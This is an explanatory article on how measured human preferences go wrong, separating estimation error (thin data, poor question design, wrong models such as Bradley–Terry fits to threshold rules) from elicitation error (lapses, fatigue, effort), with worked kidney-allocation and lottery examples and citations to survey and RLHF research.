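# Estimation error and elicitation error in measuring human preferences

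## Two ways a measured preference can be wrong

Preference measurement, also called preference elicitation, means asking people what they want or think right and working out from their answers how much they value different things. Health researchers use it to learn which side effects patients would accept for a better treatment. Marketing researchers use it to price new products, economists to value goods that have no market, and computer scientists to build people's moral judgements into automated decisions. The result is usually a set of numbers, which can be wrong in two ways. Estimation error occurs when the researcher collects too few answers, asks unhelpful questions or fits the wrong model. Elicitation error occurs when the answers do not express what the person prefers.

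Both errors can occur in a single survey. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the following pair from a study by Boerstler and colleagues, in which participants decided which of two patients should get the one available kidney.

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly work hours | 10 | 30 |
| Life years gained | 25 | 25 |
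| Elderly dependents | 3 | 0 |
| Years waiting | 5 | 1 |

A question that asks which of two options the respondent prefers is a pairwise comparison. The respondent answers a few dozen of them, and the researcher looks for a set of weights that reproduces her choices. In a common and simple model each patient gets a score:

score = w₁ × work hours + w₂ × life years + w₃ × dependents + w₄ × years waiting

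and the respondent should pick the patient whose score is higher.

Suppose the respondent picks patient A, and this is her true preference. The patients tie on life years, so we can't learn from this pair how much weight she gives them. A is ahead on dependents and waiting time, and B is ahead on work hours. Someone who cares only about dependents would pick A, but so would someone who cares only about waiting time, so one answer can't distinguish them. Even a thousand answers couldn't if, in every pair, the patient with more dependents also had a proportionally longer wait. A researcher who reports a large weight on dependents, when the respondent was thinking about waiting time, has made an estimation error even though her answer was accurate.

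Now suppose this is the fortieth pair and she is tired. She has stopped reading whole profiles, so she looks at the top line, sees 30 hours against 10, and picks B, though with a moment's thought she would have given the kidney to A. This is an elicitation error, and it will tend to make the estimated weight on work hours too high even if the researcher chose the pair well and fitted the right model.

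### From preference to answer to estimate

What counts as an error depends on the target preference, the one the study sets out to measure. The choice of target can matter a good deal for moral questions. Keswani and colleagues review evidence that people in unfamiliar settings form their preferences while they make decisions, so their first few choices may differ from later ones. Those early choices contain elicitation error if the target is the settled preference, but a researcher who wants untutored first reactions would use the early choices and treat the later ones as having drifted from the target.

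Errors can enter a published preference measurement when the respondent answers and when the researcher analyzes the answers. The respondent reads the question, works out what she thinks and replies in the study's format, such as a choice, rating, ranking or price. Elicitation error arises at this step and is the gap between her answer and the answer the target preference implies. Estimation error arises when the researcher turns the answers into an estimate.

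The choice of questions is hard to classify because it comes before both steps and can cause either kind of error. A set of pairs that cannot separate two weights causes estimation error in the analysis. But a set of pairs can also exhaust or confuse people, which makes their answers less accurate and so causes elicitation error.

Estimation error can also come from a model whose form doesn't match how the respondent decides. Keswani and colleagues give two examples from organ allocation. A respondent might give a patient's dependents more weight when the patient is young. An additive score has a single weight for dependents at every age, so the estimate falls between her weights for young and old patients and is wrong for both. She might instead follow an if-then rule that favours patients over 50, without caring whether a patient is 55 or 70. A model with a fixed weight per year of age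 will score those two patients differently, even though she treats them the same. Collecting more answers can only bring the estimate closer to the best additive approximation of her rule.

### The random utility model

People do not always answer the same question the same way. In the kidney study, participants departed from their own usual answer about 10 to 18 per cent of the time on certain repeated pairs. Researchers allow for this with a random utility model, which Louviere and Lancsar trace to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone's 1927 work on paired comparisons. In this model, each option has some value to the person plus a random amount, and the person picks the option with the higher total. The random amounts rarely change the choice when the person values two patients very differently, but they make it nearly a coin toss when the values are close.

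The size of the random part is the noise scale. In the logit model, the most widely used version, the probability that she picks A is

1 / (1 + e^(−d/s))

where d is the amount by which she values A above B and s is the noise scale. With a gap of 1 and a noise scale of 1, she picks A 73 per cent of the time. Doubling the noise scale brings that down to 62 per cent. With a gap of 3 the same doubling takes her from 95 per cent to 82.

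Only the ratio of d to s appears in the formula. Doubling both a person's weights and their noise scale would leave the proportions of A and B choices unchanged, so a researcher cannot recover the two quantities separately from choices alone. *Attribute level overlap (and color coding) can reduce task complexity* (Jonker, Donkers and colleagues, 2018) compares how consistently people answered different versions of a health survey. Its model multiplies the value part by a scale factor, which is the opposite of the noise scale in that a larger factor means more consistent choices. Because choices alone don't determine the factor's absolute size, the researchers had to fix its average at one. They could then measure only relative consistency, which was enough for their comparison.

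The random term also combines slips, indecision and features omitted from the model. Keswani and colleagues separate response noise, which arises after the person has valued both patients, from preference noise, where the weights shift from one question to the next. If she uses a feature that the researcher left out, its effect will look random too, even though her choice was not. A researcher who finds a large noise scale therefore cannot yet tell whether it comes from the respondents or the model. One odd answer does not prove much either, since a random utility model predicts that some attentive people will occasionally choose even a clearly worse option.

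### Noise and bias

Estimation error and elicitation error differ in where they arise, but either can be random or systematic. Random error, called noise, averages out as the researcher collects more answers, while systematic error, called bias, remains.

| | Noise (random) | Bias (systematic) |
|---|---|---|
| **Estimation error** | Few answers: after ten pairs, many different sets of weights still fit the choices | Wrong model: one weight for dependents, when the respondent counts them more for young patients |
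| **Elicitation error** | Careless slips: the respondent means A and clicks B | Consistent underbidding: asked what she would pay, the respondent always names less than the thing is worth to her |

Underbidding is the most troublesome of these for a researcher because the answers look reliable. A person who treats every price question as the start of a negotiation can give perfectly consistent answers, which a model will fit closely. McFadden and his co-authors (2005) cite a large literature in psychology and survey research showing that answers to some kinds of survey question are severely biased. They propose modelling how people respond to the survey together with the economic behaviour it studies.

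Careless slips blur the line between the two errors. They happen in answering, so they are elicitation errors, but they scatter the answers and so widen the uncertainty of the estimate, just as a small sample does. Some notation makes the overlap easier to see. Call the target θ and the estimate θ̂, and let θ∞ be the value that a correct analysis would reach with unlimited answers of the same kind. Then

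θ̂ − θ = (θ̂ − θ∞) + (θ∞ − θ)

Elicitation error has a lasting part, such as underbidding, and a random part, such as slips. The size of the estimation error depends on how scattered the answers are, and slips add to the scatter. Random elicitation error therefore becomes part of the estimation error, and the researcher can reduce it by collecting more answers.

Random slips do not always cancel out, however. Suppose that a respondent, when she pays attention, favours the patient with more dependents in 80 pairs out of 100, but that she slips at random in 15 per cent of all pairs. She gets 68 of those 80 right and wrongly chooses the patient with more dependents in 3 of the other 20, so the researcher records 71 per cent instead of 80. In a choice between two options, random slips move any uneven split closer to one half, and asking about more pairs only measures the wrong figure more precisely.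 King (2025), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, reports a great deal of measurement error in surveys of this general type, based on more than 13 surveys and 9,472 respondents, and warns that researchers who ignore it get biased results. He proposes adding one question to estimate how reliably people answer, then correcting the results accordingly.

The harm this does depends on what the researcher wants to report. A share, like the 80 per cent above, is distorted directly. The ratio of two weights (how many years of waiting make up for one dependent, say) is less affected, because extra noise of the same size in every comparison shrinks all the estimated weights by the same proportion.

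### Adding up the errors

Statisticians combine noise and bias in the mean squared error, which is the squared distance between estimate and target, averaged over imagined repetitions of the study:

mean squared error = bias² + variance / number of answers

Variance here means how widely single answers scatter around their average. The formula holds for an average of answers if each answer is the sum of the target, a fixed bias, and independent noise that averages zero. Averaging n answers divides the variance by n but does not change the bias.

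Suppose a concert ticket is worth $50 to each person in a group. When asked for a price, they name $10 too little on average, and their answers have a standard deviation of $20. The mean squared error of one answer is 100 + 400 = 500, a typical error of about $22. Averaging 4 answers reduces it to 200, or about $14, and averaging 100 reduces it to 104, or just over $10. The typical error never falls below $10, however many answers are averaged. A second way of asking has no bias but a standard deviation of $40, so its mean squared error is 1,600 divided by the number of answers. The biased method is at least as accurate for up to 12 answers, and the unbiased method is more accurate beyond that. It therefore makes little sense to call one procedure more accurate than another without saying how many answers each will get.

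In practice, the formula slightly understates the error. It treats bias and scatter as fixed, but both may grow if the extra answers come from the same tired people. It also assumes that the answers are independent. Vanniyasingam, in a doctoral thesis at McMaster University on health surveys, points out that one participant's answers to several questions are likely to be similar, and that an analysis that ignores this can be misleading. For estimating a whole population's preferences, fifty answers from one person are much less informative than one answer from each of fifty people.

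The formula also has no separate terms for estimation error and elicitation error. The bias includes the effects of both a wrong model and a habit of underbidding, while the second term includes those of thin data and careless slips. Researchers can estimate the second term from the scatter in their own data, but to estimate the bias they generally need something outside the answers to check against, such as what people later paid for the ticket. A comparable check is much less obvious for the weight a person gives to a kidney patient's dependents.

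### Statistical efficiency and response efficiency

The kidney survey resembles what health researchers call a discrete choice experiment, in which people choose repeatedly between options described by a few features. Specialists in these experiments make much the same distinction in different terms. Vanniyasingam divides the efficiency of a survey design into statistical efficiency and response efficiency. A design with high statistical efficiency gives narrow confidence intervals for a given sample size by using each level of each feature, and each pair of levels, about equally often. Response efficiency concerns measurement error from inattention and other unobserved influences, for instance when people face too many questions or too many options per question.

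F. Reed Johnson, Jui-Chen Yang and Ateesha Mohamed (2012) similarly describe response efficiency as how well respondents interpret and respond to the questions, in the conference proceedings of the survey company Sawtooth Software. Johnson, Lancsar and colleagues also wrote *Constructing Experimental Designs for Discrete-Choice Experiments* (2013), a task force report for ISPOR, a professional society for health economics and outcomes research. The report sets out the main ways to build such a survey and helps researchers choose among them, without endorsing any. Jonker and colleagues cite it, among other work, when they describe a fundamental trade-off in which questions that are more informative in theory are typically harder to answer, and harder questions lead respondents to become confused or tired, take shortcuts or give up.

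Statistical efficiency and response efficiency do not correspond exactly to estimation error and elicitation error. The 2012 paper lists four sources of error. Statistical error falls with the square root of the sample size. Modelling error comes from a poorly specified model, sampling error from the way the researcher recruited the sample, and response error from badly defined features, complicated tasks, inattention and fatigue. Estimation error covers statistical and modelling error. Statistical efficiency covers only statistical error, because its calculation assumes that people answer according to the model. Sampling error concerns whose preferences the study measures, so it would remain even if the study measured every respondent's preferences perfectly. Response efficiency comes up mostly in discussions of lost precision, whereas elicitation error also includes consistent biases such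 as underbidding.

Johnson, Yang and Mohamed illustrate the trade-off with a survey about two features of an illness, pain and restrictions on daily activities, each of which can be mild, moderate or severe. Using all nine combinations is statistically best, because the two features are then uncorrelated and the researcher can tell their effects apart. But two of the combinations, severe pain with mild restrictions and mild pain with severe restrictions, will seem implausible to most people. Respondents may refuse to answer, mentally replace the odd level with a more sensible one, or ignore one of the features.

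Leaving out those two combinations means respondents don't have to judge them, but it also raises the correlation between pain and restrictions from 0 to 0.5. In an ordinary linear regression, this correlation by itself increases the variance of each estimated weight by a third, which the researcher could offset by recruiting about a third more respondents.

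## How estimation error arises and how it shrinks

Recruiting a third more respondents is a modest burden if it lets a study leave out two implausible combinations. Some design weaknesses take far more answers to make up for, and no number of answers can correct a wrong model. To work out how many answers a study needs, a researcher has to start with how the model turns a preference into a choice.

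### The Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models

Two random utility models dominate the analysis of pairwise comparisons. Ernst Zermelo introduced one of them in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, whose names it carries, formalised it in 1952. It gives every item a score u, and the probability that a person chooses item i over item j is

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(uᵢ − uⱼ)/s))

where s is the noise scale. This is the logit formula again, with the gap d written out as a difference between two scores. Thurstone's model replaces the logistic curve with the normal one:

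P(i over j) = Φ((uᵢ − uⱼ)/s)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

Once their noise scales are matched, the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models give choice probabilities that never differ by more than about one percentage point. But when the Bradley–Terry model gives a choice against a strong preference a probability of 0.7 per cent, the Thurstone model gives it less than 0.2 per cent. A single mistaken answer to an easy question therefore shifts a Thurstone estimate more.

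Both models use only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change any prediction. Researchers therefore usually make the scores sum to zero. They can also compute the scores from features, as in the kidney survey, where four weights produce any patient's score. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, a survey of the statistical theory, that the Bradley–Terry model is a form of logistic regression, so researchers can fit it with or without features using the same software.

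The usual way to fit these models is maximum likelihood. The computer tries a set of scores, calculates the probability of each recorded answer if those scores were right, and multiplies the probabilities together. It then adjusts the scores to make the product as large as possible. Suppose a panel chose treatment A over B in 14 of 20 comparisons, B over C in 14 of 20, and A over C in 16 of 20. No scores reproduce all three results, because scores that give 70 per cent for A over B and for B over C also give 84 per cent for A over C, and the panel chose A over C only 80 per cent of the time. The best-fitting scores predict 68, 68 and 82 per cent.

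With small samples, this procedure can fail to produce a finite estimate. If A had won all 40 of its comparisons, raising its score would always make the data a little more probable, so no finite score would fit best. Fang and colleagues cite L. R. Ford's 1957 result that a finite solution exists only if, however the items are divided into two groups, some item in each group has beaten an item in the other. In the kidney survey, a respondent who always chose the patient with more dependents would get an infinite weight on dependents. Researchers avoid this by penalising large scores or by starting from a prior belief that scores are moderate, which biases the estimates slightly but keeps them finite.

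### How much one answer tells the researcher

It is easiest to measure precision on the scale of log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of choosing A. In the Bradley–Terry model the log-odds equal the gap between the two scores divided by the noise scale. One yes-or-no answer carries p(1 − p) units of information about them, and after n answers to the same question the standard error is roughly

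1 / √(n × p(1 − p))

For a person who is indifferent, p is 0.5 and each answer carries 0.25 units. After 20 answers the standard error is about 0.45, so a 95 per cent confidence interval around an even split runs from 29 to 71 per cent. After 80 answers the standard error is 0.22 and the interval runs from 39 to 61. Halving the error took four times as many answers. Lopsided questions need more answers still:

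| Chance of choosing A | Information per answer | Answers needed for a standard error of 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 20 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 27 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 56 |
| 99% | 0.01 | about 500 |

Answers are most informative near indifference, even though their variance, p(1 − p), is also highest there. This is because, away from indifference, the curve relating log-odds to choice probability flattens faster than the standard deviation of an answer falls. Raising the log-odds from 0 to 0.5 moves the choice probability from 50 to 62 per cent, which a moderate sample can detect. Raising them from 4 to 4.5 moves it only from 98.2 to 98.9 per cent, which hardly any survey could detect.

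*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) gives the example of an online shop that shows customers one product at a time. Most customers skip nearly everything, so the shop quickly learns that they don't want a product but learns very little about how much they dislike it. When someone almost always answers a question the same way, a few answers are enough to show the direction of the preference, but its strength remains almost unknown. Some designs therefore select questions on which the respondent is close to indifferent.

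### Which pairs to compare

With many items, precision also depends on how the comparisons link them. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, analysed this for a class of models that includes both Bradley–Terry and Thurstone. In their comparison graph, each item is a point, and a line joins two points if the researcher compares those items. The graph has to be connected, because if no chain of comparisons links two groups of items, the researcher cannot use the data to place one group relative to the other.

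The theory concerns minimax error: the error of the best possible method when the true scores are as unfavourable as the assumptions allow. It takes the pairs as fixed in advance, the noise scale as known and the scores as bounded. For d items and n comparisons, Shah and colleagues measured error in two ways. One takes the error in each estimated gap between two items, squares it, and averages over the pairs in proportion to how often the researcher asked about them. This is the squared error in the norm set by the comparison graph, and it scales as

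s² × d / n

whatever the graph looks like, provided it is connected. The constant in front depends on how large the scores can be relative to the noise, since very lopsided pairs carry little information. Maximum likelihood achieves this rate, so a cleverer method could improve only the constant.

The other measure is ordinary squared error, summed over the scores of all the items. This error depends heavily on the graph. If the researcher compares all pairs equally often, it scales as s² × d²/n. If she compares the items in a chain (first with second, second with third, and so on), Shah and colleagues show that it lies between s² × d³/n and s² × d⁴/n.

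To see where the difference comes from, suppose the researcher can collect 900 comparisons among ten items. If the noise scale is 1 and all the items are close in value, each answer carries about 0.25 units of information.

| | All pairs | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Number of different pairs | 45 | 9 |
| Comparisons per pair | 20 | 100 |
| Standard error of the gap between neighbours in the chain | 0.2 | 0.2 |
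| Standard error of the gap between the two ends | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Squared error summed over the ten scores | 0.18 | 0.66 |

The two designs are equally precise for the pairs that the chain compares directly. But the chain never compares the first item with the tenth, so the researcher has to estimate that gap by adding up nine smaller ones, each with its own error. The chain would need about 3,300 comparisons to match the overall accuracy of the all-pairs design. With 100 items, it would need about 34 times as many comparisons as the all-pairs design.

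Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama (2019), in *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, found an exact analogy with an electrical circuit in which every line in the graph is an identical resistor. When each pair receives many comparisons, the relative error of the estimates grows with the square root of the resistance between items. In a chain, the resistors are in series, so their resistances add up. When the researcher compares all pairs, current can flow between any two items by many parallel routes, so the resistance is low. These routes correspond to indirect evidence, since comparing A with C and C with B gives some information about how A compares with B.

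A researcher rarely needs all the pairs to get this benefit. Shah and colleagues show that a star design, in which every other item is compared with one reference item, achieves the best possible rate with only d − 1 different pairs. In the ten-item example, it would estimate the gap between any two non-reference items with a standard error of 0.28. That figure depends on the reference being close in value to the other items, since a reference that almost always wins would make every comparison lopsided. A design with two tightly connected clusters joined by a single pair does badly. A kidney survey could have this problem if it compared young patients with each other and old patients with each other, but included only one pair with a patient from each group.

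Shah and colleagues also tested five graphs on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In each of three experiments, 140 workers compared the areas of circles, the ages of people in photographs or the distances between cities. These tasks have correct answers, so the researchers could calculate the errors. The all-pairs graph generally gave the smallest errors and the chain the largest. The researchers warn that on real data the graphs' errors may not follow the predicted order if the model is wrong.

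### Weak preference or careless respondent

We can learn only the gap between two scores divided by the noise scale from choices, so all these standard errors are for that ratio. A respondent might take the kidney survey once when fresh and again in a hurry, with the same weights but twice the noise scale. Every fitted weight would be half as large the second time, just as if she had answered carefully but cared half as much about every feature. At the extreme, *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) models a completely uncommitted annotator as one who labels at random, which looks the same as being indifferent between every pair.

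Features left out of the model can also make the weights small. Hess and Train (2017) note in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models* that people whose choices depend heavily on such features will have small weights on all the features the model includes.

The problem gets worse when researchers compare people. Many have fitted models meant to separate differences in preference from differences in consistency. Hess and Rose, in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, argue that this is misguided, because the data determine only the product of a person's weights and their consistency. Models with a separate term for consistency may fit better, but they attribute the improvement to a more flexible description of how the products vary. Hess and Train give an example from energy programmes. If households that respond strongly to rebates also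 respond strongly to cheap loans, some households may like financial help more than others, or some may choose more consistently and so have larger estimated weights on everything. The correlation between the two estimated weights combines both effects, which the researcher can't separate.

More answers of the same kind can't distinguish weak preferences from careless answers, although this ambiguity doesn't affect ratios of weights. Separating the two takes another assumption or another kind of data. Very easy questions can help, because a person who clicks at random on a fixed share of questions will keep making mistakes however large the gap between the options, whereas a person with weak preferences will nearly always choose the option they prefer once the gap is large enough. The two patterns are almost identical when the person is close to indifferent, so the most informative questions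 for estimating a gap are poor at detecting this kind of carelessness.

Another way to reduce estimation error is to have many people compare the same items. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes models that estimate each annotator's reliability along with the scores, and can identify annotators who systematically give reversed answers. The models can do this because they assume that everyone shares the same underlying scores. That assumption is reasonable when people judge the size of circles, but much riskier for moral questions, where a thoughtful respondent with minority values would appear to be unreliable or to be giving reversed answers.

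Response times can help measure one person's preferences without assuming that others share them. The 2024 work on response times uses a model from psychology in which evidence for an option builds up, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a threshold. Evidence builds up faster when preferences are stronger. More cautious people have a higher threshold, so they take longer and choose more consistently. Choices alone reveal only preference strength multiplied by caution. Response times help separate the two, because quick, consistent choices suggest a strong preference, while slow, consistent ones could come from a cautious person with a weaker preference. In simulations based on three real datasets, adding response times made it easier to identify the option a person liked best, mainly because of questions on which preferences were strong. However, the model fixes the size of the random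 fluctuations at one, so it can't measure how much noise there was in the person's thinking.

### When the model is wrong

The models so far have had the right form, but too little data or units that were too loosely fixed. Suppose instead that a respondent follows a very short decision tree, in which she considers only whether a patient has any dependents, not how many. She chooses a patient with dependents over one without 90 per cent of the time, and is indifferent between two patients who both have dependents. The researcher fits a model that gives each dependent the same weight, using choices between patients with 0, 1, 2 or 3 dependents.

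With unlimited answers, spread evenly over the pairs in each design, maximum likelihood settles on these values:

| Pairs the researcher asks about | Fitted weight per dependent |
|---|---|
| Only patients with 1, 2 or 3 dependents | 0 |
| All six possible pairs | 0.54 |
| Only pairs in which one patient has none | 1.05 |

None of these is her preference, because she has no fixed weight per dependent. With all six pairs, the model predicts that she will choose a patient with one dependent over a patient with none 63 per cent of the time, and a patient with three over a patient with two just as often. The true rates are 90 and 50 per cent, respectively. Collecting more answers narrows the confidence interval around 0.54, but another researcher who asked about different pairs would get an equally narrow interval around a different number.

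Econometricians use the term "pseudo-true value" for the value such an estimate settles on. Halbert White, whose 1982 paper shaped the modern treatment, wrote that this limit "may or may not be consistent for particular parameters of interest". In *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026) asked when a decision-maker would be justified in acting on the pseudo-true value anyway. They found that she would be justified only in special cases, where she believes from the start that the model's errors are negligible, and that small changes to her beliefs can overturn this result. They propose wider confidence intervals that grow as the model fits worse.

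Poor fit is useful evidence that a model is wrong, but a model that fits well may also be wrong. Andrews and colleagues explain that the data can show a model is wrong by at least a certain amount, but cannot put an upper limit on how wrong it is. In the first row of the table, every patient has at least one dependent, so a weight of zero fits the respondent's choices perfectly. A researcher who used that weight to predict the respondent's choice between a patient with one dependent and a patient with none would expect either patient to be equally likely to be chosen.

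Rules of this kind are plausible for moral choices. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) includes simulated decision-makers for kidney allocation who apply thresholds to the number of dependents and use other features mainly to break ties. For other simulated decision-makers, each additional year of life gained counts for less than the one before. A researcher who suspects this pattern can replace life years with their logarithm and keep the rest of the model. Thresholds are harder to model because the researcher has to find out where they are.

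Keswani and colleagues fitted linear models to simulated respondents who made decisions using shallow decision trees. Even the best linear fit made relatively many wrong predictions, and accuracy was lower when features had many levels than when they had two. Accuracy also fell as respondents combined more features in ways the model left out, or relied on more features that the model did not include.

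Even a model that gives each item its own score, without using features, can be wrong. A person might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, perhaps because a different feature stands out in each pair. No set of scores can reproduce those choices. Fang and colleagues explain that ten items form 45 pairs, each with its own choice probability, but the Bradley–Terry model has only nine free parameters to describe them.

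A researcher could drop the Bradley–Terry model and estimate all 45 probabilities separately, but the estimates would be noisier. With 900 comparisons, each pair would get 20 answers, and its estimated log-odds would have a standard error of 0.45 near indifference, against 0.2 when the model pools all the comparisons. The pooled estimate may be biased, but it is still more accurate on average if the bias is below 0.4 in log-odds. With 3,600 comparisons, the bias must be below 0.2.

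## How fatigue, inattention and simplification distort answers

So far we have assumed that respondents answer according to their preferences, apart from random noise, and that errors come from too little data or an unsuitable model. But respondents also answer without reading the questions, tire during a session, and use simple rules to answer hard questions. Each of these causes elicitation error and leaves a different pattern in the data, so a check that detects one can miss another.

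Computer scientists have had to list such errors in order to simulate them. *B-Pref* (2021) is a set of tests for AI systems that learn from people's judgements about which of two stretches of behaviour is better. It starts with an imaginary judge who is always right, then adds Bradley–Terry noise, short-sightedness (the judge doesn't give every part of a stretch equal weight) and mistakes that reverse a fixed share of the answers. Survey respondents have other habits too:

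| Error | If the researcher repeats the question | Effect on the estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Lapse: answering without reading | The answer may change | Strong preferences look weaker |
| Falling effort: more lapses as the session goes on | The answer changes more often late in the session | Features that decide the later questions look less important |
| Deciding on one attribute | Same answer | One attribute looks all-important and the others worthless |
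| Counting the attributes on which each option is ahead | Same answer | All attributes look about equally important |
| Choosing something near the middle | Same answer | Preferences look moderate |

### Lapses

A respondent lapses when she answers without taking in the options. Researchers can test for this by asking a question in which one option is plainly worse. In the health survey described in *Is the value of a life or life-year saved context specific*, 8 of 274 respondents chose the worse option. One picked the more expensive option and said it "costs less". Most of the eight explained their reasoning sensibly and in detail, so the researchers judged them careless rather than irrational. Someone who answers at random picks the worse option half the time, so about 6 per cent of respondents probably lapsed on that question, twice the share who chose the worse option.

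Suppose a respondent lapses on a share L of the questions, and that when she lapses she is equally likely to pick either option. Then

observed probability = (1 − L) × true probability + L/2

Only half of her lapses produce a wrong answer, so if she answers 15 per cent of pairs wrongly, L is 0.3. The formula also holds for a respondent who always clicks on the left when she isn't reading, as long as the researcher randomises which option appears there.

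Suppose that when she pays attention in the kidney survey, she chooses a patient with three dependents over an otherwise identical patient with none in 90 per cent of choices, and a patient who has waited one year longer in 60 per cent. With L = 0.2, these rates fall to 82 and 58 per cent. The table adds a third, near-certain preference for comparison.

| True probability | Observed probability | True log-odds | Observed log-odds | Share of log-odds that remains |
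|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58% | 0.41 | 0.32 | 80% |
| 90% | 82% | 2.20 | 1.52 | 69% |
| 99% | 89% | 4.60 | 2.11 | 46% |

In the logit model, the ratio of two log-odds gives the trade-off between two features. If a respondent's true preferences make three dependents worth 5.4 years of waiting, but she answers a fifth of the questions at random, the researcher will estimate 4.7 years. Her lapses reduce the measured strength of strong preferences more than weak ones, because she can't choose any option more than 90 per cent of the time, however much she prefers it. Purely random inattention therefore distorts measured trade-offs, whereas a larger noise scale would have left the ratio at 5.4. Ten times as many respondents with the same lapse rate would still give 4.7. A lapse rate of only 6 per cent would give 5.1, which many researchers could accept.

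The distortion is simpler when a researcher reports shares of choices instead of logit weights. Lapses shrink every share's distance from one half by the same factor, 1 − L, so the differences between shares keep their proportions. King and his co-authors propose a correction that relies on this. They repeated the data collection for eight published political science studies and asked each respondent one question again a few moments later. On average, 77 per cent of people gave the same answer both times. A figure of 75 per cent would mean that about 15 per cent of answers were wrong. Their method assumes that everyone definitely prefers one option in every pair, so it also counts an answer as an error when someone who was close to indifferent changed their mind.

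Careful people make these errors too. King and his co-authors had already removed respondents who failed an attention check, and they found little sign that inattention explained the inconsistency. They also found that consistency hardly depended on how different the two options were. Under a random utility model, answers should be more consistent when the options are further apart, so this pattern looks more like lapses than ordinary noise.

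In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of public preferences about AI regulation in several countries, about 61 per cent of respondents passed a demanding attention check. Their preferences were slightly more pronounced than those of the full sample, as the lapse model predicts, but the results were otherwise unchanged. The researchers conclude that inattention adds noise rather than systematic bias. But the pull towards one half that inattention causes is itself a bias, though apparently a small one in this survey.

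The same pull toward one half causes more error when the true share is far from it. Surveys about sensitive behaviour sometimes use the crosswise method, in which people reveal only whether their answers to a sensitive question and an unrelated one are the same. If 5 per cent of people have the sensitive trait and a fifth of the answers are random, the researcher will estimate 14 per cent. Such surveys often give higher figures than direct questions do, and carelessness could explain this as well as greater honesty could. *The Extended Crosswise Model Adjusted for Random Answering* (2024) found that correcting for random answers always lowered the estimates substantially.

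A researcher can account for lapses by estimating L along with the weights. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes an early version in AI training, in which Christiano and colleagues (2017) assumed that people follow the Bradley–Terry model in 90 per cent of comparisons and choose at random in the rest. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) considers models of the same form but fits the random share to the data, and notes that the 2017 work does not explain its choice of 10 per cent. Here too, very easy questions help to separate lapses from ordinary noise.

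### Falling effort

A tired respondent lapses more often at the end of a session than at the beginning. Suppose the respondent in the kidney survey never lapses in the first half of the session and lapses on 40 per cent of the questions in the second half. Her average lapse rate is still 20 per cent, but the estimated trade-off now depends on which questions come late.

| Order of the questions | Years of waiting estimated to equal three dependents |
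|---|---|
| No lapses, any order | 5.4 |
| Dependents first, waiting time last | 9.1 |
| Waiting time first, dependents last | 2.6 |
| Random order | 4.7 |

Whichever feature is asked about last looks less important than it is. Shuffling the questions for each respondent prevents this, but lapses in attention still distort the answers.

Falling effort is hard to observe directly. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, followed three students who labelled about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, mainly as positive, negative or neutral. Over seven batches, agreement between the students fell from 92 to 60, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The students, especially two of the three, also became more likely to give the same label several times in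 a row, which suggests that they had stopped considering each tweet separately. Errors of this kind make a favourite label too common in the results, rather than pulling them towards an even split.

Tiredness is only one possible reason for the decline. Agreement was nearly perfect on tweets that all three students labelled within a minute of each other, and much lower on tweets they labelled more than a day apart. The later batches took longer to finish and overlapped with tests and assignment deadlines. Students who labelled a tweet in the same minute may also have been working side by side, which would have inflated the early agreement. Labelling speed did not help identify the bad labels, because although the students sped up from about 20 seconds per tweet to under 9, the largest jump in speed came while agreement was still high.

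The students were trying to identify a meaning that the tweets had. Researchers have even less to check answers against when they measure preferences, so a drift in the answers might look like a change of mind. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that changes in labellers' state during a session systematically distort the data developers use to train AI systems, and that the distortion carries over into the trained system.

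### Effort and measured risk aversion

People may also lapse because a question isn't worth the trouble. Belzil and Jagelka (2025), in *Separating Preferences from Endogenous Effort and Cognitive Noise in Observed Decisions*, built this idea into a model of choices between a safer and a riskier lottery:

P(chooses riskier) = E × P(prefers riskier) + (1 − E)/2

Here E is the probability that the person makes enough effort to choose the lottery she prefers. This is the lapse model with L = 1 − E, except that E varies from question to question. E rises when the person has more to gain from choosing well, and can fall when the question is complicated or comes late in the session.

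Even with full effort, a person may not know exactly how much risk she likes. The model represents this uncertainty, which Belzil and Jagelka call cognitive noise, as random shifts in her risk aversion. A small shift changes her choice only if she is close to indifferent between two lotteries. No shift can make her choose a lottery that is worse at every level of risk aversion, but a lack of effort can. Because cognitive noise and lack of effort produce different patterns of mistakes, the researchers could estimate both for each person.

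Their data come from 1,224 Canadian students in their last year of high school, who each made 55 such choices and received the winnings from one drawn at random. Thirty of the choices followed a simple design, in which the chance of the larger prize rose by ten percentage points with each row of a list, and the first and last rows were easy for almost everyone. The other 25 followed a more complex design, also common in research, in which the riskier lotteries had higher average payoffs but a wider spread, and no row was obviously easy. In both designs, a student who switches from one type of lottery to the other partway down a list has no good reason to switch back. Just over 10 per cent of students switched back at least once on the simple lists, compared with two-thirds on the complex ones.

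| | Simple design | Complex design |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the median student makes enough effort | Nearly 100% | About 60% |
| Median risk aversion, ignoring effort | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Median risk aversion, allowing for effort | 0.68 | 0.60 |

On this scale, zero means indifference to risk and higher numbers mean more aversion. Ignoring effort on the complex design makes the median estimate about 50 per cent too high. For example, a person with a coefficient of 0.60 would value an even chance of winning $10 or $100 at about $41, while a person with a coefficient of 0.91 would value it at about $34.

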